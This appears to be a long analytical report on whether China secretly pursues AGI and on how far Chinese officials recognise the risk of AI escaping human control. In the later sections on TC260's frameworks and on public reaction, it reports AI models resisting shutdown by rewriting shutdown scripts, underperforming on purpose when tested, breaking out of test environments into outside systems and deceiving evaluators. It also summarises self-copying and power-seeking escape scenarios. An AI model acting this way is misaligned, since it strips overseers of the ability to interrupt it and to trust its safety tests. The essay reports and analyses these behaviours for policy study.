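The argument is plausible because M is small for a programme that needs only a few laboratories. Its weak point is the assumption that p − q is large. Suppose that C is 100 and M is 10. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, silence saves 30, well above M, so it is worthwhile. If q is 0.85, silence saves only 5, which is less than M, so it isn't. These numbers are invented, but the second case looks closer to the truth, because Washington has kept tightening its controls while Chinese officials talked about factories.

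In 2026, Beijing also named AGI in a Five-Year Plan, made AI researchers ask permission to travel, and published a list of AI technologies that it wants to keep in China. A government trying to look relaxed would have avoided these steps. They suggest that Beijing values advanced AI highly, but it took most of them in public.

### What a hidden programme would need

Money would be the easiest part to hide. A sum the size of DeepSeek's first funding round, 50 billion yuan, is less than 3 per cent of China's official 2025 defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan. Orders to pursue AGI would also be easy to hide if only a few laboratories received them.

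Chips would be much harder to hide. Liang Wenfeng estimates that training one of the largest models takes 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, or 200,000 Huawei cards at four per GB300. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips of all kinds in 2024, so a secret cluster could take up to a fifth of a year's supply at the 2024 rate. DeepSeek and its competitors are trying to buy the same chips and would soon ask where they had gone.

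The state could instead stockpile chips slowly, or borrow time on existing ones. ChinaTalk's sceptic complains that China has scattered its chips among small clusters and underuses many of them. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that sends computing jobs from coastal cities to data centres in the west. The state could hide a training run among ordinary customers' jobs there, though splitting the run between distant clusters would slow it down.

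Electricity use would reveal little. With cooling, 50,000 GB300s would draw roughly 100 megawatts, and the Huawei equivalent perhaps three times as much. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws more than 700 megawatts. Satellites could photograph the building, its cooling plant and its substation, but analysts couldn't tell from the images whether it was being used to train a model for hospitals or to attempt AGI.

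The researchers would be hard to hide as well. Most of the best ones work for private companies, publish papers and have former classmates abroad. CSET has built a prototype "watchboard" that uses public information about people, institutions and research to warn of Chinese progress towards general AI. An analyst using such a tool might notice if fifty well-known researchers stopped publishing, but would probably miss fifty new graduates who had never published much.

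Some invented probabilities show why size matters. Suppose that a programme on the American scale existed, and that outsiders had a 60 per cent chance of noticing the missing chips, 50 per cent of noticing the missing researchers, 30 per cent of identifying the data centre and 20 per cent of hearing about the orders. The probability that they would miss it altogether is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.11.

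An analyst who initially put the probability of such a programme at 30 per cent should lower it to about 5 per cent after seeing no trace of one. For a programme a tenth of the size, the four chances of detection might be 10, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. Outsiders would then have a 58 per cent chance of missing it, and the analyst's estimate would fall only to 20 per cent. Both estimates are probably too low, because a security service that is good at hiding chips is probably good at hiding people too.

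The smaller programme would also be less alarming. A tenth of Liang's figure is 5,000 GB300s, which is probably less computing power than DeepSeek already has. A laboratory with that many chips would be unlikely to overtake DeepSeek, let alone OpenAI, unless it had found much better methods.

### Where the state's money goes

The state's first AI projects were small. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, the state spent only $300 million on an AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry later made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed to set up data centres with just 1,024 chips by 2025.

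Larger sums have followed. American Affairs describes a National AI Industry Investment Fund of 60 billion yuan, and says that provinces that want a share of national money usually have to commit some of their own. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan over five years, in loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity. The bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority, which ChinaTalk's believer takes as a sign that much of the money will go into large-scale compute. But the bank also promised to support robotics, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft.

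The table compares these sums with private spending. The American figures are forecasts the companies gave investors early in 2026, and they include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

| Who is spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | $8 billion | Life of the fund |
| Bank of China | $140 billion | Five years |
| Alibaba | $52 billion | Three years |
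| Amazon | About $200 billion | 2026 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $175–185 billion | 2026 |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | 2026 |

Even if the Bank of China put every yuan into data centres, it would be spending $28 billion a year, about a seventh of Amazon's forecast spending. A secret budget could add to that, but extra money is of limited use because China is short of chips.

The state's dealings with DeepSeek are more revealing, because Liang says the company works only on AGI. The national AI fund's 1 billion yuan made up less than 2 per cent of the first round, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, adds that the fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights and avoid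 a five-year lock-up. Investors valued DeepSeek at over $50 billion, so the fund owns at most about 0.3 per cent and can't outvote Liang, though its special terms may still give officials a better view of the company. The South China Morning Post notes that people had expected the much bigger state chip fund to lead the round, but Liang led it himself.

State-owned companies invested far more in the second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that, according to registration records, the new investors' partnership holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, a company now worth 615.5 billion yuan. That implies the round raised about 106 billion yuan. China Mobile provided about 7.7 per cent of it, or roughly 8 billion yuan, eight times what the national AI fund had put in. An entity under Citic Securities, another state-controlled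 company, provided about as much. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* also says the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

State-owned companies often invest in successful private ones for ordinary commercial reasons, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL each invested more than China Mobile did. Even so, state-owned companies are now paying for AGI research, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine lack of interest in AGI. But their investment is poor evidence of concealment, since anyone can look up the investors.

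### State institutes that advertise AGI

The state also funds AGI research directly, and the researchers are open about it. CSET describes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as aiming "openly" at AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a more ambitious effort in Wuhan, a large inland city, with two linked projects. In 2021 the automation institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into the city's industry. In 2022 a group led by Peking University set up an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator", with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist.

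The simulator is a virtual society that can contain millions of artificial people. Officials could use it to try out policies or to predict how crowds move and opinions spread. The developers expect their systems to become more intelligent by dealing with real factories and city life, and eventually to become AGI. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main science funder, included work on such simulations in its 2025 guide for AGI research.

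This is a state-backed attempt at AGI, but it isn't secret. Hannas and colleagues found it through newspapers, institute websites and an online map of the computing centres. In October 2024 the Peking University institute hosted a forum with "AGI" in its title.

The project also seems to have little compute. Wuhan's AI computing centre, which hosts a large model that the first group is developing as a route to AGI, had a capacity of 400 petaflops (400,000 trillion calculations a second) in September 2024. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as is standard, it is equivalent to about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had in May 2026. Some 300 companies share that capacity. Wuhan as a whole expected to reach the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s in 2025, but that total includes telecoms companies' data centres and a supercomputer for fields such as aerospace and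 genetics.

Zhu would answer that his route to AGI needs only "small data", so the size of the computer is weak evidence. If he is right, a government could easily hide an AGI programme. But the people who believe in this route want money and recognition, and they have been publicising it for years.

Hannas and colleagues go further, writing that AGI is a goal of the national government and that China and the United States are racing to build it. Their endnote to that passage cites DeepSeek's profile on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and an earlier CSET study of Chinese institutions. The evidence from Wuhan supports a narrower claim, that the Chinese state is willing to fund several approaches to AGI that are unlikely to succeed.

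### Keeping researchers and technology at home

China has made it harder for AI researchers to go abroad. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang first advised leading figures in AI to avoid the United States. The officials reportedly feared that these experts might reveal China's progress or be detained by the Americans as bargaining chips. In 2026 the advice became a requirement. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that people doing "advanced AI work" at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before travelling. By September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg was reporting that the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives.

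The State Council strengthened the legal basis for exit bans that same month. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, explains that officials may stop a Chinese citizen who breaks technology export rules from leaving if the breach could endanger national industrial or technological security. The bans have no set time limit, and officials needn't tell the person if notice might affect national security. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), analysts warn that the new rules give Beijing a "wide remit".

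A government would want rules like these if it had a secret AGI programme that one talkative researcher could expose, or if it only feared losing companies and trade secrets. InternetUA's summary of the Bloomberg report links officials' growing concern to Manus, a company founded in China that Meta bought for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo the purchase, and it stopped Manus's founders from leaving the country. Manus became known for an agent that ran on other companies' models, so its founders are unlikely to have had any AGI secrets to reveal.

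The limits are also less unusual than they sound, since Beijing has long held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state companies. But TNW's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* points out that extending them to private companies makes international research harder, and that officials may struggle to enforce them on several thousand people. The policy may also lead ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers. Beijing's willingness to risk this is decent evidence that it regards AI talent as a strategic asset, but we can infer little from it about what Beijing wants the talent to build.

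The commerce ministry's draft export controls of October 2026 raise a similar question. They would cover 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technologies for large models trained on key sensitive national data, and for agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict exports of some advanced AI chip designs.

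The proposed bans suggest that China has, or expects to have, government and military models that foreigners never see. The same is true of the United States, and a model trained on sensitive data needn't be more capable than a commercial one. The ministry would leave most foreign access to commercial models in place. Foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that companies had already made public would be exempt. A government with a secret lead would have more reason to restrict either, because foreign users can measure how good the models are.

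Officials had considered going further than the October draft. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that their discussions with companies began in June and that one option was to keep the most capable future models inside China. According to AsiaOne, the talks also covered unreleased models. The ministry gave a partly defensive reason for the draft, saying it wants to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

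### Open weights and domestic orders

Open weights are some of the best evidence against a hidden lead, because outsiders can test a model without relying on the company's description. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek publishes the same models it runs for customers and would not publish an inferior one, according to 郑 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. If so, anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model has the same one its customers use.

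Outsiders may not know what DeepSeek's researchers are using, because the company may have stronger models that it hasn't released, as American laboratories do. A secret laboratory would need more chips than DeepSeek, or much better methods, to be far ahead. DeepSeek employs many of the people in China most likely to find better methods, and it publishes much of what they find.

The state could stop companies from releasing their best models, but some officials pay for such releases. American Affairs reports that the city government of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, gives a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times as much for products with applications in manufacturing and heavy industry.

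Such rewards are better evidence than speeches to foreigners, because Chinese companies learn from them what officials want. If applications were only a cover story, Beijing would need to give somebody at home different instructions. The instructions that outsiders can see match what Beijing says publicly. In January 2026, central ministries set targets for AI in manufacturing, including 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. Premier Li Qiang met Liang early in 2025, supposedly to discuss the government's annual work report. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that the report mentioned the AI+ initiative and AI-enabled phones and computers. If Liang argued for AGI at the meeting, it seems to have had no effect.

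The founders' openness is also evidence against concealment. Several say in public that they want AGI, and any American official can read the translations. Beijing can make technology founders go quiet, as it did after cancelling Ant's share sale in 2020. If it wanted Washington to think that nobody in China cared about AGI, it would surely have asked DeepSeek and Zhipu to call their goal something else.

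### Two Soviet secrets

In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country was not at present planning to send cosmonauts to the Moon. He may well have been telling the truth. But according to Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), the Soviet leadership secretly approved a crewed landing in August 1964. The N1, the giant rocket meant for the mission, failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. Soviet officials kept denying that there had been a race, and many people in the West believed them until 1989, when visiting American engineers saw a lunar lander at an institute in Moscow.

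The denials fooled the public much more than they fooled the American government, which had satellite photographs of the N1's launch site in the 1960s. The more useful lesson is that a Chinese statement of disinterest in AGI could go out of date as quickly as Khrushchev's statement, which did so within ten months.

The comparison with the Soviet Moon programme fails in two ways. A Moon rocket taller than a thirty-storey building has only one plausible purpose, whereas a data centre has many. The Soviet Union also kept denying its programme to hide that it had lost, while Beijing would be hiding a race it still hoped to win.

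The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent. Moscow signed the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, then employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that was officially civilian. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Western governments had suspicions, but they began to grasp the programme's size only after one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected during a trip to France in 1989. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, much as a computing cluster for AGI would look like any other cluster. Pasechnik's defection also shows why a government hiding such a programme would want to control its scientists' travel.

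But Biopreparat didn't have to take scarce equipment from famous companies that were complaining about a shortage. Moscow also had to keep the whole programme secret because it was breaking a treaty, whereas no treaty forbids AGI. Beijing could run an AGI programme openly and hide only its progress, which would be easier and would make the public evidence much harder to interpret.

### Who gains from each story

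American AI labs benefit from talk of a race with China. In a 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. The date probably comes from the State Council's 2017 plan, which aimed for leadership in AI generally by 2030, but readers who don't know the plan could easily mistake it for a Chinese deadline for AGI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues for chip controls, which also slow his company's Chinese competitors. He may sincerely fear a Chinese lead, but his warnings aren't independent evidence of one.

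Analysts who see China as a threat have a professional interest too. Hannas and colleagues end their Wuhan study with a "standing plea" for serious resources to track Chinese technology, which is their own line of work. Their sources, the Wuhan institutes, hope to extend their system from the city to the whole country, and a local project sounds more important if it leads to AGI. Both the people who make a claim about Wuhan and the people who translate it for Washington may therefore have reasons to make it sound bigger.

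People who want America to slow down have the opposite incentive, because the usual objection, that China would carry on, is much weaker if China isn't racing. They will therefore be tempted to quote Ren Zhengfei on mines and cement and leave out the clause on AGI in the Five-Year Plan. They may also want to show that Beijing fears superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing doesn't believe in it.

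Chinese founders want to raise money, and when Liang's remarks became public, DeepSeek was raising its second round and preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. According to 郑, Liang promised investors that China would narrow the gap with America to six months or even three, using a fraction of the compute. That promise would appeal to investors as well as to an American official looking for proof of a race.

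Claims that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, and the American Affairs essay is one of the better examples. It supports a US victory in the competition over AI, and a secret Chinese crash programme would have suited its argument well. It concludes instead that Beijing hasn't yet settled on a single approach to AI and is letting several proceed at once.

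## Does the Chinese government know the risks?

Chinese officials have described in print how AI could escape human control. Regulators did so in September 2024, Xi Jinping spoke of preventing it in July 2026, and in November 2026 the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. But officials seem to rank other dangers higher. When the minister of state security listed the risks of AI in September 2026, he started with political security and didn't mention human extinction. The government knows about the danger, but it is much less clear how likely or close its leaders think the danger is.

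### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing harm that an AI system causes by itself, while "AI security" means protection from hackers, spies and other hostile people. A Chinese official can talk about *anquan* without specifying which of the two they mean.

TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) and as "security" in the committee's name on the same cover. The Ministry of State Security also has *anquan* in its name. The framework is the latest of three yearly documents that classify the dangers of AI, which TC260 writes under the guidance of the CAC.

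The committee's list of *anquan* risks is just as broad. It includes models that deceive their testers, but also training data of unclear origin, robots that injure people, and foreign governments that cut off China's supply of chips. Most of it is not about rogue machines, the subject a Western reader might expect in a document on "AI safety". An official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* therefore reveals almost nothing about whether he worries about rogue machines.

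*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is a better term to search for, but it is also ambiguous. A Tsinghua University research centre's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. It can mean that something stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An office agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in the first sense, but its owner can still switch it off. Passages that describe what the AI would do, or what would happen to people, are therefore better evidence than the word itself.

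### From a remote possibility to a known fault

In a 2019 white paper, three years before ChatGPT's release, the Chinese standards committee TC260 worried that greater autonomy could lead algorithms to improve themselves.

In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the committee said it couldn't rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control (与人类争夺控制权). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), summarises the passage. Apart from the self-awareness, the scenario is very close to what many Western researchers fear. They argue that a system with almost any goal can pursue it better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it might seek both without being asked. But the committee put the scenario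 at the very end of its list of risks, under ethics, and presented it as a future risk.

In September 2025 the second version added the possibility of a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before the AI gathered resources and copied itself. If the leap came first, overseers would have little time to react. The second version also added a principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trusted application, preventing loss of control"). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that an appendix puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. The appendix suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

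Chinese experts noticed the change. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates, because it brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. According to China Daily, he said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

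The third version came out on 14 September 2026. The committee says in the preface that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The committee's list of ordinary faults in AI models, which includes false answers and weak guardrails, now also includes taking permissions and resources without authorisation, hiding true abilities and refusing users' instructions.

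A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script when told to shut down, and carried on with their task. Others detected that they were in a test and performed worse on purpose. Others broke out of a test environment and into a real outside system to improve their scores. The committee doesn't name anyone, but the last example matches an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid. Both are also among the main technical worries of Western safety researchers.

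In two years the committee went from describing a distant scenario under ethics to listing faults that developers had already seen. It was probably responding to events more than changing its philosophy, since most of the incidents in the box had not yet happened in 2024.

### How much authority does a framework have?

None of the three frameworks is binding. When the state broadcaster asked why companies would follow version 3.0, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law called it a yardstick regulators can measure companies against (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). The frameworks rank well below a State Council opinion and further below anything from the Politburo.

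The frameworks are still good evidence of what the regulators' experts know. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list many of China's leading AI policy specialists, along with Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee brought in two research bodies that serve the CAC for version 3.0, as well as companies and other institutes. People at all these organisations have at least had the chance to read about AI systems that resist being switched off.

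Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic. This matters because a framework written to impress foreigners would be weaker evidence that the government knows the risks. The CAC released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, though it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and the first version had quickly led to work on Chinese technical standards. However, TC260 publishes each version in English and says it wrote the first to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

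The CAC also has a reason to keep finding new risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. The need to add something to each September's version might explain why loss of control gets more space each year, but it can't explain the examples in the box, which the drafters took from real tests.

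Ordinary viewers heard little about any of this. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the state broadcaster's summary of version 3.0, did not mention AI escaping human control. It described the framework as a matter of grading risks, testing products and dividing responsibility, and a CAC official highlighted contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the protection of personal information.

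### What Xi has said

The Politburo held its study session on AI in April 2025, between the first and second frameworks. According to the official summary, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks and challenges (前所未遇). He called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控).

This carries far more authority than anything from TC260, because Xi was instructing the Politburo, but it is also much vaguer. "Controllable" has two uses in Chinese technology policy, and both occur in the summary. Earlier in the same remarks, Xi asked for AI chips and software that are "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning that no foreign supplier can cut them off. The later phrase probably does refer to control over AI itself, but it could apply equally to preventing a chatbot from criticising the Party and to preventing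 one from copying itself to another server.

He was clearer in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him in English as asking governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also said that AI should "always remain under human control", which rules out the reading about foreign suppliers. MIRI is an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and it was collecting encouraging statements, so its memo isn't a balanced sample of Chinese opinion. But The Straits Times also reports the phrase about human control.

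Xi had a diplomatic reason to sound responsible, since he was addressing foreign guests while China was setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Risk was also the second of his four points, and the first was openness and innovation. A Xinhua commentary that Qiushi put on its website the next day condensed the point about risk into making AI "safe and controllable" (安全可控), which is roughly the position Xi had taken in April 2025.

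But Chinese officials can't treat a speech by Xi as mere diplomacy. Two months later, TC260 copied his call for laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response almost word for word into the third framework, and ended the sentence with AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The November article in *Qiushi* did the same. Both texts show that Xi's line has spread through the system, but they aren't independent evidence that anyone else had thought about this point.

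### One sentence in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi* printed the November article in its 22nd issue of 2026, under the title 如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战 ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article first lists more familiar dangers: faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Then, in the sentence that attracted foreign attention, the author writes that, even more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint (脱离人类约束的迹象), and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that don't match human expectations and might even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

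The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is slightly milder than the English because it uses 爆发 (eruption or outbreak) rather than 爆炸, the literal word for an explosion. But the idea is the same, since the author describes an outbreak of intelligence that gives machines goals of their own and endangers humanity. The author also does not limit the risk to foreign models.

The journal signs the article 青原 (Qing Yuan), probably a pen name, and gives no post or employer. Party publications often use pen names for writing teams, and *Qiushi*'s best-known one, 秋石 (Qiu Shi), sounds like the journal's own title. If Qing Yuan is also a team, the article is more than one scholar's opinion. But a pen name lets the leadership keep some distance, which it couldn't do with an article signed by a minister. Qing Yuan quotes Xi on the need for cooperation but doesn't attribute the warning about survival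 to him.

The rest of the article covers other subjects. It complains that rich countries hold most of the world's AI models and investment, that negotiations take years while the technology changes monthly, and that "certain countries" impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. It calls for computing power and training for developing countries, compatible rules between governments, shared tools for finding software flaws and fakes, and respect for each state's right to choose how it regulates AI. It says governments should draw safety red lines but leave industry room to experiment, and should build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

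None of these proposals would do much about an intelligence explosion. Qing Yuan doesn't suggest a limit on training runs, a test that models must pass before release, or a halt to AI research that AI carries out by itself. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would presumably not recommend starting with disaster relief. But the article is about diplomacy between rivals, and a cautious negotiator might start there even if he was very frightened.

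Matt Sheehan is right that no outlet of this authority had used such strong language before, but the main novelty was the outlet. TC260 had written about "human survival" two months earlier, in a much less prestigious document. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later, which suggests that nobody important inside the Party had objected.

### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its third framework. Puel reports in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) that the essay appeared in 中国网信, an outlet of the CAC. The same regulator was therefore behind both texts, yet they give very different impressions of what the state fears.

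Chen sorts the dangers into six categories, starting with political security. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, describes his first two concerns. The first is that people will use faked videos, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" to damage social stability. The second is that AI will make cyberattacks easier and help attackers collect sensitive personal information. According to Reuters, he also warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. All of these dangers come from people using AI against China, and Thorbecke finds no mention of human extinction in Chen's essay.

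Puel reads this as proof that the Party cares most about keeping its hold on politics. That is a fair description of its priorities, but it doesn't show that Chen thinks deepfakes are more likely or worse than rogue AI. Party doctrine makes political security the foundation of national security, so almost any official list of threats starts with political ones. Chen also runs an intelligence service, whose job is to find hostile people. An American spy chief might give a similar list, with threats to elections in place of threats to the Party.

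Chen's omission of extinction is more informative than the order. Five days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and his message had spread around the world. Chen may have finished his draft before then. Even so, by mid-September a minister who shared Coxon's fear had an occasion to say so and could have quoted a speech by Xi in support.

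Fear for the Party is compatible with fear of rogue AI, and may even strengthen it. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A government that tries to control what its citizens read has more reason than most to dislike that prospect. This could explain why Beijing so readily accepted in its documents that AI might escape control, while treating this as one danger among many.

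### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

China's leaders can learn about these dangers from Chinese scientists. Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental barrier to building one, expected it could improve itself recursively, and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

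Tsinghua professors Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others (2024), which warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". *Science* published the paper four months before TC260 released its first framework. Xue has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance, and Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his teaching. This doesn't prove that either man persuaded the leadership of anything, but it makes it hard to believe that nobody told the leadership about the risks.

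These scientists also warn about dangers other than extinction. Yao and Zhang helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. At the fifth, in London in April 2026, participants focused on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill might have some of the hacking abilities of a state (清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)). Western scientists signed the same statement, so the emphasis on misuse isn't unique to China.

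Less prominent researchers and institutions have also taken up the subject. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, asks how China could prevent an AI "Chernobyl", and complains that other scholars treat AI as an ordinary social risk. Weng was a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The paper came out of a state-funded research project on national security law, though it isn't a statement of the school's position. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Fudan University presented a report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) on how risks change in an age of superintelligence.

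### Those who find it remote, and the public

Many other Chinese experts and commentators are unconvinced. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried by The Straits Times, Lily Kuo imagines that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. According to a photo caption in the report, many in China see doomsday warnings as remote and "distinctly Western".

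Shutting down the national network would be a poor response to the scenario in TC260's own documents, because an AI that had copied itself to computers abroad would survive. A government that can shut down its whole network quickly does have an advantage over one that can't, but only if it notices the problem in time. That could be hard, since the examples in the third framework involve models that behaved differently when observed or hid what they had done.

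Some sceptics dismiss predictions of human extinction but still take loss of control seriously. Fang Shimin, a popular science writer, argues in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (2026) ("How dangerous is AI really?") that people who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity have read too much science fiction, since today's AI isn't truly intelligent. He repeats a joke from the head of Hugging Face, who compared AI developers talking about danger to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. But Fang thinks an AI able to reprogram itself without human involvement could get out of control and cause a major disaster.

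Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025), of Tsinghua's centre for strategy and security, argues that countries and companies compete to define the risks in ways that suit them. Dong sees this competition as a useful way to learn under uncertainty. In September 2026, the *Global Times* treated Anthropic's call to slow down as a Cold War tactic. An official who thinks that Americans exaggerate the danger to hold China back may know the arguments but distrust the people making them.

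Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come slowly, through robots, which also gives them a technical reason for calm. Recent events have made that calm harder to maintain. In August 2026, the British AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese language model with no body, had got around the limits of its test environment.

In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities who answered a survey that year were about as positive as Ipsos's Chinese respondents. But people can like AI products and still fear superintelligence. Both polls also date from before AI agents were widely used and before models started breaking into other companies' systems. They show that the leadership faces little public pressure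 to slow AI down, but they can't show what the public now thinks about the risk of extinction.

Chinese readers could have heard about the risks by the autumn of 2026. 笛苇's *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (2026), a long article on Coxon's resignation in the Guangzhou magazine 南风窗, had a headline saying that even pulling the plug is no use. It reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. *三大AI巨头齐呼刹车，令人不安的事情才刚刚开始* (2026), a commentary by 冰川思想库, borrowed a line from the novel *The Three-Body Problem* to suggest that believing humans could control AI for ever might be fatal arrogance. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), by 青州广电, a broadcaster in the small Shandong city of Qingzhou, reported a UN panel's account of how OpenAI's agents had deceived their evaluators. Chinese censors remove articles on subjects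 that the Party wants people to avoid, and AI risk evidently wasn't one of them.

### Which claim of ignorance survives?

The Chinese government had considered that AI might escape human control by September 2024 at the latest. The top leadership had considered it by July 2026, when Xi gave a speech asking the world to forestall "loss of control", a term he presumably understood. Before that speech, one could still argue that only regulators had thought about it.

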